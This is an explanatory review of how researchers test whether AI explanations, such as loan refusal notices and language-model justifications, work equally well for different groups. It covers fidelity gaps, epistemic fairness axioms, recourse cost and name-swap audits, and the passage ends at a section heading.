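# Evaluating whether AI explanations work equally well for the people who receive them

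## What it means for an explanation to work equally well for everyone

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops ways of making the output of automated systems understandable to people. Lenders, hospitals and employers use such systems to make or support decisions, and the explanations are meant to help people understand, judge and sometimes dispute the result. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) surveyed more than 300 publications in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* and observe that much of the research has assumed an explanation is worth the same to everyone who receives it. Testing that assumption means comparing groups of people. Some evaluators calculate scores from the model and its explanations. Others test or interview the people who receive the explanations, or give them a say in what the evaluation should measure.

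### A refusal notice

A lender might use a machine-learning model to screen loan applications. The model rejects a 32-year-old woman with an income of $50,000 a year and $4,000 in her account. The lender's notice lists the factors that weighed most against her, with her account balance at the top, and states that she would have received the loan with a balance of $14,000. The lender sends notices of the same form to applicants in two groups, A and B, which might differ in ethnicity or sex, or in something more directly related to reading, such as schooling or first language.

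The list of factors is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each input contributed to the output. Two common methods are SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. Both produce post-hoc explanations, which a separate method constructs after the model has produced its output.

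The sentence about $14,000 is a counterfactual explanation, which gives a change that would have reversed the outcome. Wachter and colleagues proposed this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 would have been offered a loan if that income had been £45,000. They added that the smallest sufficient change is not always the most helpful one to report, and that giving several different counterfactuals may be more helpful.

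Counterfactuals matter to applicants because they suggest recourse, the actions a person can take to obtain a different outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of Alice, whose mortgage application is rejected. "CreditScore was too low" explains the rejection but does not tell her what to do next. Advice to raise her income by $10,000 or get a master's degree gives her a way to be approved, provided that the lender does not change the model before she reapplies.

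Even a correct counterfactual can mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), the source of the figures for the 32-year-old, describes her plan to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34 with the required balance. The notice is true, and she can reasonably infer from it that she will then be approved. But the inference is invalid, because her income and age will have changed along with her savings, and a complex model may refuse that new combination.

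Real notices may contain much less. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes sample refusal forms with checklists of reasons, and under its *Appendix C to Part 1002* a lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt the application. The lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. European law puts more weight on whether the reader can use the explanation. In one case, an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The court suggested that it could be appropriate to state how far different personal data would have changed the result, and it ruled that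 merely handing over an algorithm is not enough. Whether a given notice enables people to understand and challenge a decision has to be tested, and the answer may differ between group A and group B.

### Biased models, unequal explanations and unequal use

Research on explanations and fairness addresses three different questions, and an answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to another.

Some researchers use explanations to help auditors look for bias in a model. If the attributions show that the model relies on postcode for group B but on income for group A, it may be judging the groups by different rules, regardless of how applicants understand the notice. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) formalizes this idea as a criterion called Equal Treatment. A model meets it when its Shapley values, the attributions that underlie SHAP, are statistically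 independent of group membership. The criterion is stricter than equal approval rates, because a model can approve two groups equally often for different reasons.

Others ask whether explanations are equally good for cases from different groups. Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024), in *On Explaining Unfairness*, treat this question separately from detecting bias. They describe comparing groups on average fidelity (how closely an explanation reproduces the model's behaviour), stability (whether similar cases get similar explanations) and sparsity (roughly, how few factors an explanation contains). Quality parity means equal scores on such measures. If fidelity were lower for group B, its notices would describe the model less accurately than group A's.

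Equal function means that recipients in different groups can understand, judge and act on their explanations equally well. This requires explanations to be accurate as well as readable. A lender could achieve quality parity without equal function if every notice reproduced the model perfectly but cited "excessive obligations in relation to income", a phrase that a reader with experience of credit understands at once and a first-time borrower may not. If the notices to group B misstate the model, its members may answer every question about them correctly and then spend two years saving for a loan they will not get.

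Equal function also differs from how fair a system seems. In *Mapping the Potential of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Fairness*, Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues (2024) distinguish eight fairness aims that explanations might serve. They point out that people can perceive a system as fair even when it fails formal criteria. Equal function is closest to the aims they call empowering fairness (practical information for contesting a decision or obtaining recourse) and informational fairness (truthful, understandable and relevant information). Groups A and B might give the notice the same fairness rating in a survey even if one group could use it better than the other.

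### The group in the case and the group reading the explanation

In the refusal notice, the applicant is both the decision subject, the person about whom the system makes or supports a decision, and the recipient, the person who reads the explanation. In a clinic, different people fill these two roles.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows clinicians who examined infants for signs of cerebral palsy with the help of an AI system. An early version displayed only a number. It gave one infant a risk of 1%, which matched the clinicians' own conclusion, but a clinician called Hanne was troubled by having only the number. She wanted to compare the system's assessment with her own, rather than see technical detail about features. The developers then built a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second window. When the system put another infant's risk at 8% and the clinicians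 had found no signs, Hanne and a colleague immediately looked at the last 30 seconds, where the graph rose, and checked them against their own observations.

"Equal between groups" can refer here to groups of infants or groups of clinicians. An evaluator can ask whether the graph is as accurate for girls as for boys, or whether newly qualified staff catch the system's errors as often as experienced staff. A graph that is less accurate for some infants puts them at a disadvantage even if every clinician reads it equally well. The infants' parents may also receive explanations, and they have their own needs. Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues (2024) note in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI* that physicians may have to explain a diagnosis in different detail to colleagues and to patients.

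This distinction limits what a computed audit can establish. The audit calculates metrics from the model, the data and the explanations, without human participants, so its group labels describe the decision subjects. In lending, those labels also describe the readers, so a finding about group B's cases can easily be mistaken for a finding about how well group B understands the explanations.

### Epistemic fairness

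Popoola and Sheppard give equal function the name epistemic fairness: the equal ability of all groups to understand and act on explanations. Their framework starts from a condition on the explanations alone, which they call conditional invariance. With the letters adapted to the loan example, it reads:

P(E(X) ∈ S | R = r, G = A) = P(E(X) ∈ S | R = r, G = B)

X is the information the model has about a person, and E(X) is the resulting explanation. G is the protected attribute, which takes the values A and B. R is the set of features relevant to the task, excluding the protected attribute and its proxies (features such as postcode that carry information about it). S is any set of possible explanations. The equation has to hold for every value r of R. This means that among people who are alike in every relevant feature, the mix of explanations should not depend on which group they belong to.

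The condition fails if, among applicants with the same income, balance and debts, 30% of those in group A and 60% of those in group B receive a notice with the account balance at the top. A model that follows fixed rules can still produce such a gap if it uses postcodes, which vary among people whose relevant features match. The condition is hard to verify because each applicant appears in the data as a member of only one group, so the auditor has to find or construct a counterpart in the other group and justify the match.

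From this condition and the existing metrics, Popoola and Sheppard derive five axioms for a fair explanation system:

- Process consistency: similar people in different groups get similar explanations.
- Counterfactual stability: a person's explanation stays much the same if the protected attribute changes and nothing else does.
- Distributional parity: the explanations for group A, taken together, have about the same distribution as those for group B.
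- Actionability symmetry: the average cost of recourse is about the same in both groups.
- Epistemic accessibility: the actual recipients can comprehend, contest and act on explanations equally well across groups.

Existing metrics approximate everything on this list except epistemic accessibility, for which Popoola and Sheppard found no quantitative metric. The last step of their six-step audit workflow is therefore a study with participants from the affected groups. Auditors compute similarity, stability, distributions and recourse costs from the model, the applicants' data and the explanations, none of which shows whether readers understand the explanations. Suppose the lender sends the same notice e to everyone, and let u(e, g) be the share of readers in group g who understand it. Equal function still requires u(e, A) to equal u(e, B), but the other axioms don't constrain u, so it has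 to be measured with people from each group.

Actionability symmetry comes closest to reflecting recipients' circumstances, but it compares calculated estimates of how hard a change would be for them. The calculation may treat an extra $10,000 in savings as equally hard to reach for an applicant whose parents can lend the money and for one who supports her parents.

Equal function can conflict with conditional invariance. Menon and colleagues advise developers to consider several explanations, each targeted at a different kind of user, instead of one comprehensive version. Translating a notice for group B satisfies the invariance condition if E(X) means the underlying scores, but choosing a different counterfactual for group B because its members can more easily act on it changes the content and violates the condition. An evaluator who adopts both standards has to decide which differences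 between explanations count as faults.

### How equal explanations might fail unequally

Popoola and Sheppard describe several ways explanations with matching scores could serve some groups worse than others. They present these as established, but the research they cite is often too weak to show that, so the proposed mechanisms are more useful as hypotheses.

Framing can make an explanation work better for one group than another. A lender can write that an applicant's credit score is too low or that 50 more points would change the decision, and applicants may respond differently to the two wordings. This creates inequality only if the lender words notices differently for different groups or the same wording discourages one group more than another. An average effect of wording doesn't show that either is happening.

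Recourse is infeasible when people can't make the change an explanation recommends. "Increase your income by $15,000" may be mathematically the same advice for both groups but out of reach for applicants who face discrimination at work or live far from better-paid jobs. A comprehension test would miss this problem because these applicants may understand the notice perfectly. An evaluator would have to ask what applicants can do, or follow what they later do.

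On cognitive access, Popoola and Sheppard write that explanation complexity interacts with educational background to produce dramatically different comprehension rates. This is plausible, but the study they cite, Lünich and Keller's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Academic Performance Prediction* (2024), barely tests it. Lünich and Keller showed 1,047 students in Germany one of four decision trees for predicting academic performance. The trees had either two levels or up to five decision rules, and a stated accuracy of 65% or 95%. The students then rated how well they understood the tree and how fair they found it. Simpler trees raised perceived fairness by increasing self-rated understanding, but the hypothesised effects were small or absent. The study did not test whether the students had understood the tree correctly, and because they were all in higher education, it provides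 little evidence about people with little schooling.

The evidence is even weaker for suppressed contestation, the idea that people from marginalised groups challenge automated decisions less often because of their position relative to the institution, even when the explanation gives them good grounds. Popoola and Sheppard credit Menon and colleagues with documenting this, but that work is a position paper on what developers and policymakers can learn from informed consent in medicine, not a study of who contests decisions. To test the idea, researchers would have to give people from marginalised and non-marginalised groups equally good grounds for a challenge, confirm that they recognised those grounds, and then count the challenges.

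The last problem is miscalibrated trust, where some recipients may accept a faulty explanation without question and others may dismiss a sound one. Popoola and Sheppard add that people who have experienced discriminatory automation can have rational grounds to distrust even an accurate explanation, in which case a better-written notice may not help. Lower trust in group B is therefore not in itself evidence of a problem with the notice. The evaluator needs to know whether people in each group trust correct explanations more than incorrect ones.

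### Epistemic injustice

Epistemic fairness is narrower than epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wrongs done to people as knowers. One form is testimonial injustice, in which a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's group. Another is hermeneutical injustice, in which a society lacks the shared concepts that some of its members need to understand their experience or convey it to others. Suppose a woman in group B calls the lender to report an error in her file, and the clerk discounts her word because of her accent. This could happen even if she understood her notice completely. Or suppose her community saves through informal clubs, and the lender's data have no category for them. Even a perfectly clear notice would then describe her as having no savings.

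Popoola and Sheppard place their own concept at a later stage than such wrongs. It concerns whether everyone has equal access to a given explanation, so a system could satisfy it while relying on categories that misrepresent some applicants from the start. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) applies Fricker's term to another inequality, between developers, who can inspect a model's internals, and patients, applicants or defendants, who often receive only vague rationales. Comparing one group of recipients with another would not reveal this inequality, since both may be equally badly informed.

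### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) introduced a widely used way of sorting evaluation methods by whether people take part and how realistic the task is.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. The researcher picks a formal property, such as the number of factors in the notice, as a stand-in for quality and calculates it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model, though it can also be used when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

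In human-grounded evaluation, people do simplified tasks. They might choose the better of two explanations, or use an explanation to predict the model's output for a given input. In a counterfactual simulation, they say what must change for the model to produce a desired result. For the loan notice, a researcher could describe a fictional applicant and ask what would have led to approval.

In application-grounded evaluation, researchers observe real users doing the real task, or domain experts doing a shortened version of it. Explanations written by humans are an important baseline. Here the researcher would follow people the lender has actually refused and record whether they spot errors, dispute them and succeed when they reapply. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard this as strong evidence because it tests whether the system serves the purpose it was built for. This kind of evaluation is also the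 most demanding to carry out.

Both of these levels count as human-centred evaluation, but neither compares groups unless the researcher designs it to. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend human-grounded studies where the target community is hard to reach, since lay participants are cheaper and more numerous. That is sensible for finding out which format people generally read fastest. But when the question is whether explanations work equally well for two groups, the people who are hard to reach may be group B, and a study that replaces them with easily recruited volunteers can't make the comparison. Formal stand-ins can also leave out group B. If experiments with group A show that notices with fewer factors are easier to follow, a researcher still needs evidence from group B before using the number of factors to score notices for both.

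## Computed audits: comparing explanation quality between groups

Computed audits test for quality parity, and most published ones follow the same steps:

1. Train the model on part of the data and keep the rest for testing.
2. Generate an explanation for each test case.
3. Score each explanation on some quality, such as how closely it matches the model.
4. Average the scores within each group.
5. Test whether the groups differ by more than chance would produce, and repeat the process with other random splits of the data.

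The usual choice for the last step is the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether one group's scores tend to rank higher.

### How an average can hide a gap

Suppose the lender audits 1,000 decisions, 900 about applicants in group A and 100 about applicants in group B. For each decision, LIME fits a simple model, and the auditor checks whether it gives the same answer as the lender's model. The two models agree in 95% of group A's cases (855) and 80% of group B's (80). The overall agreement rate of 93.5% obscures the rate for group B, which is 13.5 percentage points lower. The simple model contradicts the decision it is supposed to explain in one in five of group B's cases, compared with one in twenty of group A's.

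Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, defined two measures of such gaps. Let f(x) be the model's answer for case x, E(x) the answer of the simple model used as the explanation, and L a measure of agreement (here 1 if they match and 0 if they don't). The fidelity for group j, which has N_j cases, is:

F_j = (1/N_j) × Σ L(f(x_i), E(x_i)), summed over the cases in group j

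F is the same average over all cases. The maximum fidelity gap from average is the shortfall of the worst-served group:

Δ = max_j (F − F_j)

The mean fidelity gap amongst subgroups is the average difference between pairs of groups, where G is the number of groups:

Δ_group = [2 / (G(G − 1))] × Σ |F_j − F_k|, summed over all pairs of groups

In the loan example, Δ is 13.5 points and Δ_group is 15. Δ depends on the sizes of the groups. If each group had 500 applicants, overall agreement would be 87.5% and group B's shortfall from that average would be only 7.5 points, even though its explanations would be no better. An auditor who reports only Δ can therefore understate a problem that affects a large group.

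### Fidelity, stability, sparsity and faithfulness

In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured fidelity in two ways other than agreement on the answer. For models with known weights, such as logistic regression, they counted how many of the explanation's top five features were also in the model's own top five. For other models, they added a little random noise to every feature outside the explanation's top five and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. If an explanation lists the right features, changing the others slightly should make little difference.

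To measure stability, the researchers added noise to all the features and compared the new explanations with the original. An applicant who earns $50,010 should receive the same main reason as one who earns $50,000. They also measured consistency by explaining the same case several times, since methods such as LIME rely on random sampling and can give a different explanation on each run.

Sparsity is the number of features whose importance exceeds a threshold. Dai and colleagues treat it as a sign of how easily people can understand an explanation, but they don't consider unequal sparsity a fault in itself. The model may use more information about one group, in which case shortening that group's explanations would make them less accurate.

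Researchers who study language models more often use the term faithfulness, which means how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on. They usually test it by deleting the words the explanation marks as important and checking how the output changes. All these metrics require numerical importance scores, so they don't apply directly to explanations that language models write as prose.

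### The first audits

Balagopalan and colleagues audited models that predicted income, bar exam success, death in intensive care and reoffending. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each dataset. They used LIME and SHAP to explain individual predictions. As simplified copies of the whole model, they used a small decision tree and a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature.

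The largest shortfall from the average was 21.4 points, for LIME explanations of a neural network that predicted bar exam results for students in five racial groups. Most gaps were much smaller. On the intensive-care and reoffending data, no group fell more than 1.2 points below the average.

The worst-served group was sometimes the majority. On the income data, LIME's explanations of the neural network differed by 20.6 points between men and women, but the worse-served group was only 6.9 points below the average. These figures imply that this group made up about two-thirds of the cases, which in this dataset means men.

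The size of the gap also depended heavily on the measure. The 20.6-point gap is in agreement on yes-or-no answers at a 50% cut-off. For the same explanations, the gap was 3.0 points by AUROC, which measures how well the explanation's scores separate the model's yes cases from its no cases across all cut-offs.

SHAP's gaps between groups were always zero when the explanation used all the model's features, because SHAP's attributions then add up exactly to the model's output. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanation to fewer features, as a lender would in a short notice.

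In a concurrent study, Dai and colleagues found that SHAP was among the methods most prone to gaps. They tested six attribution methods on data about credit, student performance and reoffending, again with a linear model and a neural network. Of 162 combinations of data, model, method and metric, 30 (18.5%) showed a statistically significant gap, compared with about eight expected by chance. Gaps were most common in sparsity and in the noise-based measure of fidelity (31% of combinations each), and appeared only once in consistency. SHAP showed gaps in 30% of its combinations, compared with 4% for MAPLE, another method that fits simple local models.

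The contradictory results for SHAP come from different definitions of fidelity. A method can reproduce the model's output perfectly for both groups and still rank the features less accurately for one of them. Dai and colleagues also found that in half of the settings with any gap, the gap appeared in only one metric, so an auditor can't rely on a single metric.

### Where the gaps come from

One possible cause is that other features carry information about group membership. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this on the intensive-care data by keeping only ten features that had no measurable association with the patient's sex. The gaps in agreement for the simplified whole-model explanations fell to 0.6 points or less. When they did the same with the law-school data, the models gave every student the same answer, so the gap was zero only because there was nothing left to explain. This is a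 reason to check that a model still works before treating a small gap as a success.

They also tried two remedies. Retraining LIME's simple models with extra weight on the cases those models had got wrong reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets. Balancing the number of cases from each group before fitting the decision trees mostly made little difference.

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, investigated causes by simulating 20,000 people whose outcomes followed known rules. They changed one condition at a time and measured the fidelity of LIME's explanations. Neural networks had the largest gaps:

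| Condition in the simulation | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|
| The disadvantaged group makes up a small share of the training data | 1.6 points |
| The model lacks a variable that affects the outcome | 1.6 points |
| The training data cover only part of the disadvantaged group's range (covariate shift) | 4.5 points |
| A feature relates to the outcome differently in each group (concept shift) | 27.6 points |

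Concept shift could easily occur in lending. If members of group B save through informal clubs, a low bank balance may be a much weaker sign of their ability to repay than it is for group A. Collecting more data from group B would not remove that difference. When Mhasawade and colleagues raised men, the worse-served group, from 5% to 50% of the training data in the real income dataset, the neural networks' gaps fell by less than one point.

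Hiding the group label from the model did not reliably reduce the gaps either. In the simulations, it narrowed them when group membership had no effect on the outcome beyond the other variables, but widened them when it did.

### Gender gaps in explanations of language models

The early audits used tables of data, in which a person's sex is a single column. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) extended the method to text. They applied six attribution methods to five language models: BERT, TinyBERT, RoBERTa-large, GPT-2 and FairBERTa, which was trained on text altered to reduce gender bias. All five are small by current standards, and the largest has about 355 million parameters. The attribution methods were SHAP, LIME and four that use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's numerical representation.

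Dhaini and colleagues scored the explanations with seven metrics:

| Property | Metric | What it calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Comprehensiveness | Fall in the model's confidence after deleting the most important words |
| Faithfulness | Sufficiency | Fall in confidence when the model receives only the most important words |
| Faithfulness | Soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency | Versions of these tests that mask part of each word's representation, depending on its importance |
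| Complexity | Sparsity | Share of words with an importance score above a threshold |
| Complexity | Gini index | How far the importance is concentrated on a few words |
| Robustness | Sensitivity | Largest change in the explanation that a small change to the input can cause |

The main dataset, GECO, contains 1,610 pairs of sentences that are identical except for gendered words, such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence about a man. The models had to identify the gender of the whole sentence or of its subject. A second dataset had 1,675 pairs written with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models had to recognise gender stereotypes in them. For a third, the researchers turned criminal records from the COMPAS dataset into short texts and had the models predict reoffending. These records were not paired, so the men and women also differed in ways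 other than gender.

Of 5,040 runs, 3,647 (72.4%) showed a statistically significant gap between male and female texts, and 2,761 (54.8%) had an effect size of at least 0.2. Across attribution methods, the share of runs reaching that effect size ranged from 49% for Integrated Gradients to 60% for a variant that multiplies its scores by the input. Gaps were most common on GECO, where gender determined the answer.

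To test whether biased training data caused the gaps, Dhaini and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on GECO alone, which is perfectly balanced between the genders. More than 80% of these runs still showed significant gaps. In the main experiment, the models had also classified male and female sentences almost equally well, so an audit of accuracy alone would have found almost no problem. BERT, for example, correctly identified 99.6% of male and 99.1% of female sentences in the whole-sentence task.

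Dhaini and colleagues conclude that attribution methods can contribute to the gaps. Their experiment rules out biased text as the only cause, but it doesn't separate the method's effect from the model's. In GECO, the male and female sentences being compared also correspond to the model's two possible answers. A model could do very well by answering "female" when a sentence contains female words and "male" otherwise. Deleting "she" would then change its answer, but deleting "he" would not, so comprehensiveness would be higher for female sentences even with unbiased data and a perfect attribution method.

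Some of the results fit this explanation. For a given model, the faithfulness gaps often had the same direction across attribution methods, which Dhaini and colleagues take as a sign that the direction depends more on the model than on the method. For gradient explanations of GPT-2 on GECO, the comprehensiveness gap varied so much over five runs that some runs must have favoured male sentences and others female ones. That looks more like a chance effect of training than a consistent disadvantage for women.

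The COMPAS task is closer to a real decision, but its results also need careful interpretation. Dhaini and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer gaps between groups, partly because RoBERTa-large had few on this dataset. But their accuracy figures show that RoBERTa-large gave every COMPAS case the same answer, so its explanations are weak evidence of how a working model of that size would behave.

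### Whether the gaps are large enough to matter

The share of significant results is a poor measure of the size of the gaps, and it also depends on the test. Dai and colleagues compared five averages per group, one from each run, and could detect only very consistent differences. Dhaini and colleagues compared hundreds of individual texts within each run, which makes small differences much easier to detect. Their 72.4% therefore doesn't mean that gaps are four times as common in language models as in the earlier audit.

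Dhaini and colleagues report effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a random explanation from the higher-scoring group scores higher than a random one from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% with no difference. A reader would be unlikely to notice a difference this small from one explanation. Some reported values are far higher, including averages above 15, but even a tiny absolute difference can produce a d that large when scores hardly vary within each group.

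Fidelity gaps are easier to interpret. In the loan example, 15 more of every 100 explanations contradict the decision in group B than in group A, which could matter if applicants act on them. Even so, a simple model can match the decision to refuse an applicant but produce the wrong reasons, which are what the applicant reads.

Balagopalan and colleagues estimated the practical harm by simulating an admissions officer who uses a model's predictions and explanations to select law students. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in the accuracy of decisions about men and women. The researchers calculated that unfair explanations could cause more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. The simulation assumes that explanations influence the officer as strongly as they influenced participants in earlier experiments on a different task, and the researchers call for studies with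 users to check the result.

A threshold might be more useful than an average. Popoola and Sheppard describe a metric by Zhao and colleagues that compares the share of explanations in each group that reach a minimum quality. A lender could use it to compare the share of people in each group who receive a notice too inaccurate to rely on. But the metric doesn't determine where to set the minimum, so someone would first have to find out how inaccurate a notice can be before it misleads people.

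### Tests that flip the protected attribute

Differences between group averages can reflect real differences between the people in them. An attribute-flip test avoids this by comparing each person with a copy who differs only in the protected attribute. Popoola and Sheppard describe a version by Germino and colleagues called Explanation Difference, or EDiff. With φ_j for the importance of feature j, n for the number of people and G for the group label, it is:

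EDiff = (1/n) × Σ_i Σ_j |φ_j(x_i, G = A) − φ_j(x_i, G = B)|

Suppose the lender's model takes the applicant's sex as an input. For the 32-year-old woman, the account balance contributes −0.30 to the score, her income −0.10 and her sex −0.05. When the auditor changes only her recorded sex, the contributions become −0.25, −0.10 and 0. The differences add up to 0.10, and EDiff averages these totals over all applicants. An EDiff of zero means that changing the recorded sex never changes an explanation.

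Dhaini and colleagues apply the same idea to their sentence pairs, but they compare the quality of the two explanations, whereas EDiff compares their content. A comparison of content doesn't show whether either explanation is accurate, since two accurate explanations can differ completely and two identical ones can both be wrong.

The main weakness of a flip test is that changing only the entry for sex doesn't show what a woman's record would have looked like if she had been a man. Her occupation, salary and career breaks stay the same, although sex may have influenced all of them. A model that never receives the applicant's sex automatically scores zero, even if it uses occupation as a stand-in for sex. A causal model could adjust the other entries too, but the auditor would then have to defend its assumptions about how sex affects them.

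Auditors can also match similar people from different groups and compare the explanations they receive. Popoola and Sheppard report that Wang and colleagues used this method on eight datasets and found that models could be fair in their outcomes but not in their explanations, or the reverse. Matching doesn't require invented records, but the result depends on which people the auditor considers similar.

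### Comparing the cost of recourse

To check actionability symmetry, auditors search for the easiest change that would reverse the model's decision for each person it refused, then compare the average effort those changes require in the two groups.

The result depends heavily on how the auditor defines the cost of recourse. Suppose a typical refused applicant in group A earns $80,000 and needs $8,000 more in savings, while one in group B earns $40,000 and needs $6,000. The applicant in group B needs less in dollars but more as a share of income (15%, compared with 10% in group A). Both calculations are correct, so the auditor has to justify the choice of unit before claiming that either group is worse off.

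The auditor also has to decide how to treat people for whom the search finds no possible change. A group can look better off if the audit leaves out its members who have no way to get a loan.

A gap in recourse cost often reflects the model and the applicants rather than the explanations. If group B's refused applicants are further from the approval threshold, even perfectly accurate explanations will show a higher recourse cost for them, and rewriting the notices would not help them. The comparison is still useful because it can reveal a burden that fidelity and stability scores miss, but the remedy may be to change the lending criteria.

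### Indices of epistemic unfairness

Economists use indices to summarise how unevenly a population shares its income. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose applying the same indices to what they call epistemic goods, such as credibility, attention and access to the concepts people need to interpret their experience. They begin with a deficit, the distance between an ideal condition I* and the actual condition I:

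Δ_I = |I* − I|

For testimonial injustice, I* could be a speaker's reliability and I could be the credibility listeners give them. For hermeneutical injustice, the comparison is between the interpretive resources that exist in a society and those a particular person can reach.

The indices then summarise how a good is distributed. The Gini index, for example, is the average difference between two people divided by twice the overall average. If three of four loan applicants understand their notice (a score of 1) and one doesn't (0), the index is 0.25. It would be zero if everyone understood equally, whether well or badly. The index also doesn't depend on which applicant failed to understand, so it can't show whether group B is at a disadvantage. For that, the auditor would have to compare group averages or use a measure of separation such as the dissimilarity index, which shows how far two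 groups are concentrated in different places or categories.

Quaresmini and colleagues demonstrated the indices on a simulated social network of 100 agents in two equal groups. A recommender system either left the agents' influence unchanged, repeatedly boosted one group, or boosted a random half of the agents. The random boost made attention more unequal overall, while boosting one group separated the groups more, which illustrates why one index is not enough.

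The simulation measured inequality in attention and in the agents' opinions, but it contained no explanations or human readers. A higher opinion score is also not obviously a benefit in the way that a higher income is. Quaresmini and colleagues acknowledge that finding valid stand-ins for epistemic goods is a central challenge. Their indices could summarise the results of a comprehension test, but they don't replace the test.

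### Whether anyone understood

Sparsity and the Gini index of word importance are the metrics that come closest to measuring understanding, since people may find an explanation with fewer important factors easier to follow. But neither metric uses any information about readers, so neither can show whether they do. A notice with the single reason "excessive obligations in relation to income" is as sparse as one that says "you owe too much compared with what you earn", even if readers find the second easier to understand.

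Computed audits can still find faults that readers would miss, because an applicant cannot tell when a notice misrepresents the model. Dai and colleagues consider studies with people a critical complement to their framework, and Dhaini and colleagues leave such studies to future work.

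## Audits of explanations written by language models

When a lender puts numerical scores from SHAP or LIME into a fixed template, applicants with identical scores get identical notices. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes each explanation from scratch, so two applicants with the same file may get different reasons, or the same reasons in explanations that differ in length, tone or vocabulary.

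*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the person a model describes and the person who is asking. A lender might ask a model to write a notice about a named applicant, who might then paste the notice into a chatbot and ask what to do next. A model could treat every name alike when writing notices and still give some people vaguer advice when they ask for help, so each task needs its own audit.

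The person asking can reveal their identity through a name, dialect or writing style, or by stating it. Names are hard to interpret because they often suggest both ethnicity and social class. Abeliuk and colleagues conducted a case study with Chilean names, using three models and nine kinds of task. They found systematic differences in vocabulary, stance and content, most consistently in answers about employment.

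### Changing the name in the case

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, May 2026) tested how GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B justify decisions about different people. It used 80 test cases, 20 each on hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each case had two versions that differed only in the person's apparent gender, race, age or religion, or a combination of these. The models were asked to explain decisions stated in the prompt, not decisions they had made themselves, so the study could compare the wording of the explanations but not their accuracy.

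Veldanda calculated eight measures for each explanation and took the absolute difference between the two versions:

| Measure | What it calculates | Average gap | Largest average gap for one model and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words | 29.9 | 115.4 (Qwen3, medical) |
| Elaboration | Estimated number of distinct reasons | 3.7 | 9.0 (Qwen3, hiring) |
| Sentiment | Negative to positive tone, from −1 to 1 | 0.36 | 0.67 (GPT-OSS, credit) |
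| Hedging | Uncertain phrases per word, with more weight for "unclear" than for "often" | 0.010 | 0.023 (Qwen3, hiring) |
| Grade level | US school grade implied by sentence and word length | 2.0 | 5.0 (Claude Sonnet, legal) |
| Word variety | Different words as a share of all words | 0.045 | 0.148 (Qwen3, medical) |
| Specialist terms | Share of words from a list for each field | 0.011 | 0.037 (Qwen3, medical) |
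| Link to the decision | How much the explanation changes when the model has to justify the opposite decision | 0.13 | 0.50 (GPT-OSS, legal) |

A few extreme pairs raised the averages. The median gap in length was 13.5 words, less than half the mean. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. Long preliminary reasoning may have left little room for the shorter answers, because Veldanda limited responses to 512 tokens (word fragments) and removed Qwen3's reasoning before scoring.

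All eight gaps were statistically significant, but this is weak evidence of bias. Veldanda tested whether the absolute gaps were above zero. Because an absolute gap can't be negative, almost any variation in wording would give a significant result, even if it had nothing to do with the person's group. The effect sizes have the same problem. Veldanda divided the average absolute gap by the spread of the gaps and got values between 0.46 and 0.86, some of which count as large by convention. Purely random differences that followed a bell curve would give about 1.3.

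The signed differences are more informative because they show which group got more. Explanations about women were 17.3 words longer on average than those about men. Explanations about Muslims contained 1.55 fewer distinct reasons than those about Christians, but this result rests on only eight cases. Explanations about racial minorities were 2.2 words shorter than those about white people, but this difference was not significant. Of the 25 signed differences in the study's main comparison, four were significant, compared with about one expected by chance alone.

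Veldanda also tried two instructions on Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. One was to ignore personal characteristics, and the other was to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Both reduced the gap in the explanations' link to the decision by 78–95%, although a model could achieve this by writing equally generic text about everyone. GPT-OSS's gap in the number of reasons also fell, from 4.2 to about 3.2. Neither instruction significantly reduced the gaps in length, tone, hedging or vocabulary. Veldanda suggests that training has built these gaps into the models. Random variation would explain the result just as well, since an instruction to ignore someone's religion has no effect on differences that religion didn't cause.

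### Measuring ordinary variation first

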